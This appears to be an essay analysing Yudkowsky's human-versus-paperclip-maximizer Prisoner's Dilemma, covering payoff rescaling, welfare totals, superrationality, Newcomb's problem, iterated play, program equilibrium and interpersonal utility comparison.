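When both players have the same payoffs, the condition for purity simplifies to R being at least the average of T and S. Axelrod's definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma requires R to be greater than this average, so that the players can't escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. He reads this as a condition on each player's own preferences, meaning that each player prefers mutual cooperation to an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.

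*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) has the same inequality in the form 2R > T + S, but reads it as a preference of the group, where 2R is the sum of both players' payoffs when they cooperate and T + S is the sum when one exploits the other. Unlike Axelrod's reading, this one can fail when one player's payoffs are rescaled. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and we multiply Column's by ten. Column still prefers mutual cooperation to an even chance of exploiting and being exploited, because 20 is more than 15. But the two players' payoffs now sum to 22 when both cooperate and 30 when Column defects alone, so the group's preference is reversed.

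Axelrod's condition is also stricter than purity when the players have different payoffs. Suppose that, compared with mutual cooperation, one player would gain 3 by exploiting and lose 1 by being exploited, while the other would gain 1 and lose 4. The first player would prefer a coin toss over who exploits whom to mutual cooperation, so the game fails Axelrod's condition. But the game is still pure, because the product of the gains (3 × 1) is less than the product of the losses (1 × 4), which means no lottery over who exploits whom is better for both players than mutual cooperation.

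The group reading matters in practice when researchers judge behaviour by total payoff. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game scenarios for assessing AI safety risks, uses the total as one of its measures of welfare and acknowledges that this assumes comparable utilities. A language model generated its payoffs. In all 490 of its Prisoner's Dilemmas, 2R exceeds T + S, by an average of 56% of the distance between the highest and lowest payoffs and never by less than 14%. Small errors in the payoffs therefore wouldn't change which outcome has the highest total, but rescaling one player's payoffs could. At the average margin, multiplying one player's payoffs by more than about 3.5 makes the total highest when only that player defects. At the smallest margin, a factor of about 1.3 is enough.

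### Adding lives to paperclips

To add the two players' payoffs, we have to decide how many lives a paperclip is worth. Let *w* be that number in billions, and assume for simplicity that every life counts equally.

| | Total | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2 + 2*w* | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |
| **Only the humans defect** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only the maximizer defects** | 3*w* | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |
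| **Both defect** | 1 + *w* | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |

Mutual cooperation has a higher total than seizure by the humans alone if 2 + 2*w* is greater than 3, so *w* must be above one half. It has a higher total than seizure by the maximizer alone if 2 + 2*w* is greater than 3*w*, so *w* must be below 2. Mutual cooperation therefore maximizes the total only if a paperclip is worth between half a billion and two billion lives. The total is highest when only the humans seize if a paperclip is worth less than that, and when only the maximizer seizes if it is worth more.

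The "impartial observer" from the comments on Yudkowsky's post and that observer's critic both do the sum correctly. The observer sets *w* at 1, while the critic would presumably set it at or near zero, which favours the humans.

The rate *w* is separate from *k*, the humans' own concern for paperclips. An arbitrator could set *w* at 1 even if *k* is zero.

The same two thresholds apply to the claim that defecting hurts the other player more than it helps the defector. If the humans seize from a cooperating maximizer, they gain a billion lives and the maximizer loses two paperclips, so the loss is greater than the gain only if *w* is above one half. If the maximizer seizes from cooperating humans, it gains one paperclip and they lose two billion lives, so the loss is greater only if *w* is below 2. The claim also needs a common scale in the prison story, where testifying takes one year off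 the defector's sentence and adds two to the partner's. It depends on a year in prison being about as bad for one prisoner as for the other.

A very similar claim passes the test: each player would lose more by being exploited than it would gain by exploiting. For the humans, this compares a loss of two billion lives with a gain of one billion, and for the maximizer, a loss of two paperclips with a gain of one. A writer can easily establish this claim and then treat it as the claim about hurting the *other* player more.

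In general, with the humans as Row, mutual cooperation has the highest total, or ties for it, when the exchange rate *w* is between (T_r − R_r)/(R_c − S_c) and (R_r − S_r)/(T_c − R_c). The lower limit is no greater than the upper one exactly when the dilemma is pure, so a pure dilemma has at least one such exchange rate and an impure dilemma has none. But every Prisoner's Dilemma also has exchange rates at which exploitation has a higher total than mutual cooperation, because the lower limit is above zero and the upper limit is finite. Kuhn and Moresi therefore treat the distinction between pure and impure dilemmas as separate from the one between utilitarian and nonutilitarian dilemmas.

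In Yudkowsky's scenario, a range of rates favours cooperation only because seizing substance S wastes some of it. Suppose again that there are four units of S, each enough for a billion lives or one paperclip. If somebody could hand them out without destroying any, the highest total would come from giving all four to the humans if *w* were below 1, and all four to the maximizer if *w* were above 1. An even split would never do better than both. Yudkowsky writes that the maximizer should "just let us have all of substance S", and adding up the payoffs supports him for anyone who thinks a paperclip is worth less than a billion lives.

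*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) shows that the same problem affects the *price of anarchy*, a standard measure in economics and engineering of how much selfish behaviour reduces the total payoff. It is the best possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In the paper's two-player example, it is 6/4. Tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but changes the price of anarchy to 13/8. A Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives the same figures. In that game, the tripling also changes which outcome has the highest total, from mutual cooperation to the one where that player defects and the other cooperates.

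### Units and zeros

Finding the outcome with the highest total requires a common unit but not a common zero. If we add 10 to all the maximizer's utilities, every total rises by 10 and their order stays the same. But the extra 10 could make it false that the humans are better off than the maximizer in some outcome. Ratios of totals, such as the price of anarchy, also need a meaningful zero.

Axelrod simulated a population of strategies for the repeated game in which each strategy multiplied in proportion to its average score, so the scores needed a meaningful zero. Adding the same large number to every score would have made all the strategies multiply at nearly the same rate. He says in a note that nowhere else in the book do the payoffs have to meet such a strong requirement.

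Shilov and colleagues avoid the problem of units by multiplying the players' payoffs instead of adding them, a measure called Nash welfare. In the paperclip game, mutual cooperation has the highest product, 2 × 2 = 4, and tripling the maximizer's payoffs triples every product without changing their order. But adding 10 to the maximizer's payoffs does change the order, because the product becomes 24 for mutual cooperation and 30 for a lone seizure by the humans. Shilov and colleagues therefore measure each payoff as a gain over one fixed outcome, such as getting none of the resource. *GT-HarmBench* lists Nash welfare among the measures that require comparable utilities. That seems too strong if the payoffs are gains over a fixed outcome, though raw payoffs would still need a reason for where their zeros are set.

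### Equal gains and higher stakes

The claim that both players gain equally by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation needs a common scale, because its truth depends on the unit chosen for each player's utility.

One could measure each gain as a share of the distance between that player's worst and best outcomes. The maximizer's gain is then 33% and the cautious humans' gain is 24%. These percentages pass the test, since rescaling a player's utilities changes the gain and the distance by the same factor. But concluding that the maximizer gains *more* also requires assuming that going from worst to best counts equally for both. That assumption is a *normalisation*, a rule that fixes the zero and unit of each player's utility, and it needs its own justification.

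The humans also seem to have more at stake, because they could lose three billion lives and the maximizer only three paperclips. If this means that the humans have stronger preferences, the claim fails the test in the same way. It may still be true if it means that what happens to the humans matters more morally. The maximizer feels nothing, so perhaps nothing bad happens to it when it gets no paperclips. Many people would find that argument convincing, but its common scale comes from a moral view, not from the two players' preferences.

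Even trying to beat the other player requires a common scale. Axelrod advises players not to judge their success by the other's score, and notes that anyone who wants the biggest possible lead is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's lead is the other's deficit. With *w* at 1, the humans in the paperclip game lead by 3 if only they seize, trail by 3 if only the maximizer does, and are level in the other two outcomes, so mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection for players who care only about the lead.

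### What the indignation is about

Yudkowsky writes that cooperating doesn't even seem fair, because it asks for "so great a sacrifice by us, for so little gain". The sacrifice is the additional billion people humans could save by defecting against a cooperating maximizer, and the gain is the two paperclips the maximizer gets if they cooperate instead. "Great" and "little" are judgments based on human values, by which a paperclip in another universe is worth about zero. On the maximizer's scale, two paperclips are two-thirds of the way from its worst outcome to its best.

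This doesn't make the indignation a mistake, because humans can only judge the outcomes by their own values, and most would be horrified by anyone who set *w* at half a billion lives. But it does mean that a neutral party needn't accept the indignation as a finding about the two players' utilities. By the maximizer's preferences, going from seizing alone to mutual cooperation gives up a paperclip for two billion human lives that have no value.

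The indignation and the claim of mutual gain also rest on different comparisons. The indignation comes from comparing mutual cooperation with the humans defecting alone, which would save three billion people instead of two billion. The claim of mutual gain compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which would save only one billion. A reader can be as indignant as Yudkowsky intended and still agree that saving two billion is better than saving one billion. Mutual cooperation also has a higher total than mutual defection, even when *w* is zero, because 2 + 2*w* is twice 1 + *w*.

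The indignation does count against telling the humans that they should be satisfied with mutual cooperation because it is best overall. By their own values it isn't best, since they would rather have the third billion. Their reason to care about mutual cooperation is that it is better for them than mutual defection.

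## Reasons to cooperate with an agent that wants something else

The humans and the maximizer both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but if nothing connects their moves, each side does better by seizing substance S. So an argument for cooperating has to show that the moves are connected or propose a way to connect them. None of the usual connections requires the two sides to want the same thing, but the best-known one requires them to reason alike, and it isn't obvious that a human and a paperclip maximizer do.

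### Hofstadter's letter

Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, describes a Prisoner's Dilemma that he offered to twenty friends in 1983. Each friend had to choose whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would earn $3 each, two defectors would earn $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator would earn $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told them not to consult anyone and to care only about their own winnings.

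He hoped they would cooperate. If reasoning alone can determine what to do, he argues, it must give everyone the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. All rational players will therefore choose the same letter, and they will choose C because $57 is better than $19. He calls players *superrational* if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so.

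Hofstadter denies that this involves any mysterious influence. When a child corrects her answer from 49 to 39, she changes her mind about what the other children have written, but their answers stay the same. Likewise, a player who settles on C should conclude that the others have settled on C too, even if their answers are already in sealed envelopes.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. One defector, Sidney Nagel, decided that his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the other choices as fixed, in which case D always pays more. This is the reasoning of *causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by its expected effects. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's view. He assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators.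 Then he worked out that D would earn him about three times as much as C. Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his own mind as a model of everyone else's until this last step, and forgot that the others would take it too.

Even the cooperators Douglas Hofstadter quotes had other reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about being cheated than about cheating, Charles Brenner didn't want a magazine to report him as a defector, and Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin.

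The comparison with arithmetic has a weak point, which is that Hofstadter arrives at C roughly by asking which answer would have the best results if everyone gave it, and a child can't solve a sum that way. A causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players will choose the same letter but maintain that the letter is D. The $57 is then only what they would have got if rationality had required C. Hofstadter's defenders can reply that the question is about what to do, so the results of each answer matter, as they don't in arithmetic. But one player's choice is only a sign of what the others do, not a cause of it, and the two camps disagree about whether to count results that a choice indicates but doesn't cause.

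### How strong must the connection be?

*Evidential decision theory* does count them. It recommends the action that would lead one to expect the best results on learning that one had taken it. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as oneself with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then yields R with probability *q* and S otherwise, and defecting yields P with probability *q* and T otherwise. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

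*q* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Here T − S is the advantage of being the defector if the moves differ, and R − P is the advantage of cooperating if they match. For the maximizer, and for humans who care only about the average number of lives saved, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. For the cautious humans, whose utilities are 0, 1, 1.41 and 1.73, it is about 81%. They need to be more confident that the moves will match because they particularly dislike risking the outcome in which nobody lives. Both figures depend only on ratios between a player's own gains, so rescaling that player's utilities doesn't change them.

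With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that the other player makes the same choice is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two of his friends picked at random made the same choice about 56% of the time, which is no more than one would expect if each had independently defected with a probability of 70%. Being clever and receiving the same letter therefore doesn't seem to have made their choices match very often, though the friends didn't know this in advance and might reasonably have expected to be more alike.

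The formula assumes that a match is equally likely whichever move a player makes. To drop that assumption, let *a* be the probability that the maximizer cooperates if the humans do, and *b* the probability that it cooperates if they seize. Cooperating saves 2*a* billion people on average and seizing saves 1 + 2*b* billion, so cooperating is better only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half. A maximizer that cooperates nine times out of ten whatever the humans do gives them no reason to cooperate, because their choice should not change how likely they think it is to cooperate.

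The same calculation applies to *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose moves are correlated with the other player's faces the same choice, although some philosophers think the two puzzles differ in important ways. In Yudkowsky's table, the opaque box corresponds to the two billion lives saved if the maximizer cooperates and none if it doesn't, and the transparent box corresponds to the billion that the humans always gain by seizing.

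On the evidential view, taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is better if it raises the chance of finding the million by more than 0.1 percentage points, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1 million. In the paperclip game, the certain gain is half as large as the uncertain one, so cooperating is better only if it raises the chance that the maximizer cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. Someone could therefore sensibly take only the opaque box when the predictor is mediocre and still defect against the maximizer.

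Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the predictor has already filled them. Philosophers still disagree about this choice. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than those for it.

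Even on the evidential view, learning too much about the other players can remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads everybody's replies to a game like Hofstadter's and has learned to predict them extremely well. The postal worker tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now gives almost no further evidence about what the others will do, so defecting is better. But the postal worker tells all the players something similar, so nearly all of them defect and earn less money than if they had heard nothing.

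Superrationality doesn't always recommend cooperating with certainty, either. Hofstadter considers players who all cooperate with the same probability *p*. In the paperclip game, each side would then average 1 + *p*, in billions of lives or in paperclips, so it's best to cooperate with certainty. But in the impure dilemma mentioned earlier, with payoffs of 5, 2, 1 and 0, each player would average 1 + 3*p* − 2*p*², which is highest when *p* is 75%.

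### Is the maximizer enough like us?

Allan Crossman, the commenter who described the humans' choice as one between a billion lives and two paperclips, saw only one possible argument for cooperating: that the maximizer would do whatever the humans did. He couldn't imagine how that could be true. Oesterheld distinguishes two reasons for expecting players to make the same choice. They may both be rational, and so both make whatever choice is rational, or they may have similar ways of deciding.

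The argument from common rationality seems to apply more easily to the maximizer, since an agent that is good at getting paperclips has presumably worked out how to make decisions. But very capable reasoners can disagree about what rationality requires, as the dispute over Newcomb's problem shows. One commenter on *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma* argued that two rational players can't make different choices, which leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Another replied that if the humans cooperate and the maximizer defects, the maximizer gets its favourite outcome, so it is hard to see why defecting was irrational. The reply seems right, unless one has already established that reason requires cooperation.

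Two agents can decide in similar ways without having similar goals. Hofstadter's friends each wanted money for themselves, so in a sense they had different goals. If two players had exactly the same goal, there would be no dilemma. A commenter on *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested imagining a maximizer that thinks exactly as we do but values paperclips instead of what we value. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes a mind's values can be separated from its way of reasoning.

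Another commenter saw nothing symmetrical about the two choices, since one is for the sake of lives and the other for the sake of paperclips. No physical feature makes the two moves the "same", but a player who cooperates always gives up one unit of what it wants and gives the other player two units of what the other wants. A general rule for choosing could refer to that pattern, so a human and a maximizer could follow the same rule, though this doesn't show that they do.

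The maximizer also lacks many of the motives that lead people to cooperate, such as Dennett's distaste for cheating and Brenner's concern for his reputation. If the humans hold back because seizing feels mean, they learn nothing from this about an agent without such feelings. Only the part of their decision that comes from abstract reasoning could be evidence about the maximizer's decision.

Yudkowsky's own condition is that he would cooperate if he thought the maximizer would take only one box in Newcomb's problem with him as the predictor. He wants to know whether it would give up a certain gain because he might have foreseen its choice. To put numbers on something similar, suppose there is a probability *c* that the maximizer cooperates exactly when it predicts that the humans will, and that otherwise it always defects. Its predictions are right with probability *r*. Cooperating saves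 2*cr* billion people on average, and seizing saves 1 + 2*c*(1 − *r*) billion. Cooperating is better when

*c*(2*r* − 1) > ½.

If the maximizer predicts perfectly, cooperating is the better choice for the humans only if they are more than 50% confident that it is the cooperative kind. That threshold rises to 62.5% if its predictions are right 90% of the time, and no degree of confidence is enough if they are right only 75% of the time.

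Even if the maximizer knew exactly what the humans would do, it would still defect if it followed causal decision theory, because defecting gets it one more paperclip whatever they choose. It has a reason to match their choice only if it thinks their choice depends on its own. So the humans would also have to understand the maximizer fairly well, but the scenario gives them almost no information about how it thinks, so 75% looks too optimistic.

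Two players can follow the same rule and still make different moves. Suppose both sides follow evidential decision theory and initially believe there is a 78% chance that their moves will match. That is enough for the maximizer to cooperate, but the cautious humans need 81%, so they seize. Once either side works this out, it can no longer believe the 78% figure. Superrationality doesn't require shared values, but the players' problems must be similar enough for the same reasoning to give the same result.

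### A hundred rounds

Yudkowsky stipulated that the two sides would never meet again. If they did expect to meet again, they could cooperate without thinking alike. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d*, often called the *discount factor*, that another will follow. Each side cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect R + *d*R + *d*²R and so on, which comes to R/(1 − *d*). A player who defects immediately gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Defecting is no better than cooperating if

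*d* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the paperclip game, the chance of another round must be at least 50%. For the cautious humans it must be at least about 43%, if they add up their utilities round by round. Caution makes cooperation easier here, although it raised the threshold for correlated choice. The third billion lives, which the cautious humans could gain by defecting, matter less to them than the second billion, which they would lose in later rounds.

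The humans need to know only that the paperclip maximizer prefers more paperclips and responds to what they did in earlier rounds. Causal decision theorists can accept this argument for cooperating, because each move affects later ones. But cooperation isn't guaranteed. If each side expects the other to defect in every round whatever happens, each does best by defecting in every round too.

The argument also depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. In *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the two sides play exactly a hundred rounds, with millions of lives at stake in each instead of billions. No round follows the hundredth, so both defect in it. Nothing done in the ninety-ninth can change that, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. This saves 100 million people and gets the maximizer 100 paperclips, half of what steady cooperation would have achieved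 for each side.

Yudkowsky thinks it is inconsistent to accept defection in a single game and then look for excuses to reject it in the repeated game. Several readers replied that the two cases differ. In a single game, dominance is enough to justify defection. The argument that works backward from the last round also requires each side to be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. If the humans cooperated in the first round, that certainty would be gone, and the maximizer would have to reconsider what they might do next.

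Even a small chance that the maximizer will reciprocate can make cooperation worth trying. Suppose the maximizer either always defects or plays *tit for tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's previous move. If it always defects, humans who play tit for tat save 99 million people, one million fewer than if they had always defected. If it plays tit for tat, humans save 200 million people by also playing tit for tat, but only 102 million by always defecting. So they risk one million lives for a chance to save another 98 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of meeting tit for tat is above 1/99, or about 1%. A maximizer that isn't naturally reciprocal could reason in much the same way about the humans, and cooperate for a while to keep them cooperating.

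The last round is still a problem for humans whose only reason to cooperate is that the game repeats. One commenter told Yudkowsky not to kill a million people by cooperating in that round, which is good advice for those humans. Yudkowsky told another reader that his strategy applied equally to every round, provided the maximizer behaved as he expected. His argument for cooperating depends on how the maximizer reasons, so it would be the same if there were only one round. He said he might well switch to tit for tat if the maximizer behaved differently.

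### Programs that read each other

Letting one side see the other's move before choosing doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers who don't care about each other and whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return any help he received. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests.

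It would help more if each side could verify how the other was bound to respond. Suppose each side has to leave its move to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code. A simple program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The humans and the maximizer could both submit this program, since it doesn't have to mention lives or paperclips. If one side submitted it, the other couldn't gain by submitting anything else, because the first side's program would then defect. Mutual cooperation would therefore be an equilibrium between programs. But the arrangement is fragile, because one extra space in either text would make both programs defect.

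A more flexible program might run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each waits for the other to finish and neither ever moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty with simple conditional intentions. If one player intends to do the same as the other, and the other intends to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both intentions.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, get round this with a result from mathematical logic. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. This seems just as circular as before, but it works:

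1. Let H be the statement that the humans' program cooperates, and M the statement that the maximizer's program does.
2. If there were a proof of "H and M", there would be a proof of each part. The humans' program would find the proof of M and cooperate, and the maximizer's program would find the proof of H and cooperate. So "H and M" would be true.
3. Anybody can establish step 2 by reading the two programs, and the logical system in which the programs search can prove it too.
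4. Löb's theorem says that if such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.
5. So there is a proof of "H and M". Given enough time, both programs find what they are looking for and cooperate.

The two programs can be written in completely different ways, so the human and maximizer programmers don't have to think alike. Neither program can be exploited, as long as the logical system proves only true statements, because neither cooperates without a proof that the other will. A program of this kind also cooperates with one that cooperates unconditionally, in which case the humans save a billion fewer lives than they would have by seizing. To avoid this, the philosopher Peter Danielson designed a program that is meant to cooperate only if the other program would cooperate in return and would defect if it didn't cooperate.

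Causal decision theorists have no objection to this, because the choice of program affects what the other program does. The postal worker's predictions gave players a reason to defect because they concerned moves that wouldn't change, but learning that the other side's move depends on their own program can give players a reason to cooperate.

But the humans must be able to read the maximizer's real program and show it theirs, and neither side can be free to switch at the last moment. One commenter on *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* doubted that the maximizer could verify anything about us from another universe. Humans also don't have readable code, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public.

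### When one side has more at stake

All these arguments are for mutual cooperation, but both sides may be able to do better than that if there are several games with different stakes. Suppose some humans and a maximizer play for billions of lives and a few paperclips, while another human and another maximizer play for a few cents and hundreds of paperclips. All the payoffs are losses, and all the humans and maximizers care about the results of both games.

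| | Game for lives | Game for cents |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2 billion lives; 2 paperclips | $0.02; 100 paperclips |
| **Only the humans defect** | no human loss; 8 paperclips | no human loss; 400 paperclips |
| **Only the maximizer defects** | 5 billion lives; no paperclips | $0.08; no paperclips |
| **Both defect** | 3 billion lives; 4 paperclips | $0.04; 200 paperclips |

Each game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both sides cooperate in both games, the total loss is two billion lives, two cents and 102 paperclips. If instead only the humans defect in the game for lives, and only the maximizer defects in the game for cents, the total loss is eight cents and eight paperclips. The humans would gladly pay another six cents to save two billion people, and the maximizer would much rather lose eight paperclips than 102.

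Neither side has to decide how many paperclips a life is worth, because each compares its own losses in one game with its own losses in the other. If both sides judge gambles by their average outcomes, each game is pure, meaning that no lottery within it would be better for both sides than mutual cooperation. The improvement is possible only because the humans care more about one game and the maximizers more about the other.

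In practice, a player may know about only one of the games. A maximizer in the game for lives would then see only that it was losing eight paperclips so that some humans could lose nothing. It couldn't tell that the humans had more at stake without comparing lives with paperclips. The possibility that the opposite game exists somewhere is a weak reason to accept a loss.

One could reply that the players should follow the policy they would have chosen before knowing which game they would be in. Suppose a fair coin flip determines which of the two games they play. If both sides always cooperate, the humans lose an average of a billion lives and one cent, and the maximizer loses an average of 51 paperclips. If the side with more at stake defects and the other cooperates, the humans lose an average of four cents and the maximizer loses an average of four paperclips. Both sides would choose the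 second policy before the coin lands.

The two games don't have to be equally likely. The maximizer gives up an extra six paperclips in the game for lives and saves 100 in the game for cents, so it gains on average if the game for cents has a probability above 6/106, or about 6%. The humans gain on average with almost any chance of playing for lives. The players need evidence about which games were possible, which can be evidence about a coin or a range of likely situations. No second game has to take place.

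But once the coin has landed, one side wants to back out. If the humans defect in the game for lives, the maximizer loses eight paperclips by cooperating and only four by defecting. Oesterheld discusses a simpler case called *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Someone who would pay gains $4,950 on average, but after seeing tails, they only lose $100 by paying. An *updateless* agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that was best before it learned the result.

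An updateless maximizer would accept the eight-paperclip loss if it expected the humans to follow the same policy in the game for cents. As in a single game, it would have reason to expect that only if the two sides reasoned similarly, had a binding agreement or could read each other's programs.

### Partners who will never meet

Oesterheld extends Hofstadter's argument to agents who can't interact. He thinks we probably live in a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many distant agents who think about these problems much as we do. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. They can achieve one more unit of what they want, or do something worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. One of those agents cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her world is already full of them, but it also contains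 a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If each helps the other, each gets 100 units instead of one.

Cooperation is much easier to justify here than in the paperclip game, because an agent loses one unit by helping and gains 100 if it is helped. On the evidential view, helping is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the other agent helps by more than one percentage point, compared with 50 in the paperclip game. Each agent can do this calculation in its own units.

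The number of agents also matters. Oesterheld describes a version of Hofstadter's game in which each of 20 players can either give $2 to every other player or take $5. If one player's giving makes each of the others more likely to give by *g*, it adds 38*g* dollars to that player's expected winnings, which is more than $5 only if *g* is above about 13%. With a thousand other players, *g* would have to be above only 0.25%. Oesterheld thinks we usually have better evidence about other people on Earth than our own choices provide, but we know so little about distant agents that our choices may be some of the best evidence we have about them.

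A causal decision theorist will reply that nothing we do can affect these agents, however large the universe is. Someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no reason here to help strangers in other universes. Oesterheld notes that causal decision theorists would sometimes commit themselves to cooperating, for instance before someone makes copies of them to play against, because the commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. But a commitment made now can't affect distant agents that already exist.

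The proposal also needs partners who care about what happens far away. Yudkowsky's maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so once the connection has collapsed, humans have nothing to offer it. But partners don't have to be able to repay the particular agents who help them. If we help agents who can't help us, others who reason similarly may help us even though we can't help them.

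Later writing has tried to make this more practical. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* says it is too laborious to work out a detailed compromise between everyone's values before each decision. It proposes rules of thumb instead, such as helping other cooperators' values when this requires little sacrifice and not harming them for little gain.

*Universes can specialize* (2026) applies the economic idea of comparative advantage to universes. Suppose our universe is poor at making the "widgets" we want but good at making "diamonds", which agents elsewhere want. Some of those agents may live where widgets are easy to make. Everyone could then get more of what they want if each universe made what it was best at. The post compares making only what you want yourself to defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It suggests that advanced civilizations could simulate one another to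 find out what others value and who cooperates, which would make the case more like that of programs that read each other.

One commenter on the post pointed out that trade normally moves goods to the people who want them, and couldn't see how anyone would benefit from goods that must stay in another universe. The post's author agreed that the proposal depends on caring about goods in other universes. Another commenter objected that what other universes produce is fixed, so making fewer widgets oneself can only be a loss. This is Nagel's argument. The author replied that a good predictor's expectations depend on how one makes decisions, as in Newcomb's problem. For anyone who rejects that reply, the possible gains from specialization are no reason to specialize.

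Two parties can each check that they prefer an exchange, but when thousands of value systems compete for the same resources, a cooperator must also decide how much to do for each of them. Oesterheld suggests that all cooperators should maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. He admits that putting different agents' utilities on a common scale is difficult, a problem that exchanges between two parties avoid.

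## Whether the utilities of different agents can be compared

Adding human lives to paperclips requires an exchange rate, *w*, which so far anyone could set as they liked. If there were a true answer to how the maximizer's gains compare with the humans', only one rate would be right. Economists and philosophers have long doubted that there is a true answer even for two humans. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) begins with an admission by Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher best known for wanting to maximize total happiness, that adding one man's happiness to another's was like adding 20 apples to 20 pears. Binmore thinks rational ethics would have almost no content if nobody could compare utilities.

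### Levels, gains and what they measure

Suppose you can't use your ticket to a Mozart concert and want to give it to a friend. You will probably ask which friend would enjoy it most. The example is from the economist John Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). To answer the question, you compare the friends' *gains* from the concert. You don't need to compare their *levels*, meaning which friend is happier to begin with.

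The exchange rate *w* is a comparison of gains, which utilitarians need because they rank outcomes by total utility. A rule that society should do the best it can for its worst-off member, as in one version of John Rawls's theory of justice, requires comparing levels of utility instead.

With von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, anyone who can compare levels can also compare gains. Suppose we knew that the humans are as well off with nobody saved as the maximizer is with no paperclips, and as well off with three billion people saved as it is with three paperclips. Saving three billion people would then be as large a gain for the humans as three paperclips would be for the maximizer. Each side's own scale relates its other gains to that one, so we could compare those too. But being able to compare gains isn't enough to compare levels, because two agents can gain equally from very different starting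 points.

*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) adds a third kind of comparison, based only on whether each person is above or below some dividing line, such as the one between pleasure and pain. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that without interpersonal comparisons, no method of combining individual preferences into a collective ranking can meet four modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Any of the three kinds of comparison is enough to avoid this impossibility.

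People also use "utility" to mean different things, including strength of preference and welfare. In an example from *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974), two children want different soups for lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to clam chowder. Adam's preference is stronger, but that doesn't establish that he would benefit more from getting his way, because people sometimes want things that do them little good. Schulz points out in *Intraspecific economics* (2025) that we may also value something highly although it is unpleasant, such as confronting somebody about racist behaviour. In humans, strong preferences and large benefits still tend to go together. The maximizer has preferences but no feelings, so comparing its preferences with ours could give a completely different result from comparing its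 welfare with ours.

### The sceptical argument

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. He thought we could never discover the difference if it were in the same proportion for everything. A person who felt everything a thousand times as intensely would still make the same choices. Lionel Robbins (1932), whose work persuaded many economists to give up comparing different people's utilities, argued that introspection can't reveal the difference either, since nobody can look into anyone else's mind.

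We can set out the sceptical argument as follows:

1. We learn about other agents' utilities only from their choices.
2. An agent's choices, including its choices between gambles, determine its utilities only up to rescaling.
3. So nothing we could learn would tell us how one agent's unit compares with another's.
4. If nothing we could learn would answer a question, the question has no answer.
5. So there is no answer to the question of which of two agents gains more.

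Step 2 is correct, and it is why so many claims about the paperclip game failed the rescaling test. Steps 1 and 4 are easier to dispute.

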